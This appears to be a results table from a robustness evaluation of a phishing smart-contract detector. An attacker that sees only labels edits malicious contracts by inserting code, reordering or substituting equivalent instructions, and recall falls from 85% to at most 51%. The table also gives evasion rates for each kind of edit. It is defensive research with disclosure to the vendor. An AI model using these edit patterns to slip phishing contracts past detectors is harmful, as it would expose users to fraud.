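| Malicious contracts | 200 phishing contracts, each from a different near-duplicate group; no group shared with training data |
| Attacker | Sees labels only; 20 queries per contract; computing time and working hours stated |
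| Permitted edits | Inserted code, reordered instructions, equivalent instructions; compiler version and size limit stated |
| Validity check | Replay on a private fork; unedited contracts replayed as controls; 34 contracts had only broken passing variants and count as failed attacks |
| **Main result** | **Recall fell from 85% to at most 51% (44–58%)** |
| Evasion rate | At least 68 of 170: 40% (33–48%), calculated by contract |
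| Budget curve | 8% after 1 query, 22% after 5, 31% after 10, 40% after 20; still rising |
| By edit family | Inserted code 24%, equivalent instructions 19%, reordering 10% |
| Missing verdicts | 10 contracts, counted as caught; robust recall is 46% if the system passes them |
| Repeated runs | Number of runs per variant, rule for combining them, result of resubmitting unedited contracts |
| Precision in use | At 1 malicious contract in 1,000: 7.8% before the attack, 4.9% after |
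| Comparison | Detector B on 110 contracts both catch: A 25%, B 31%; difference 5.5 points (±8.3) |
| Not tested | Attackers with full access, attacks split across contracts, combined edits |
| Materials | Verdict logs and file hashes public; working variants sent to the vendor and one independent laboratory |
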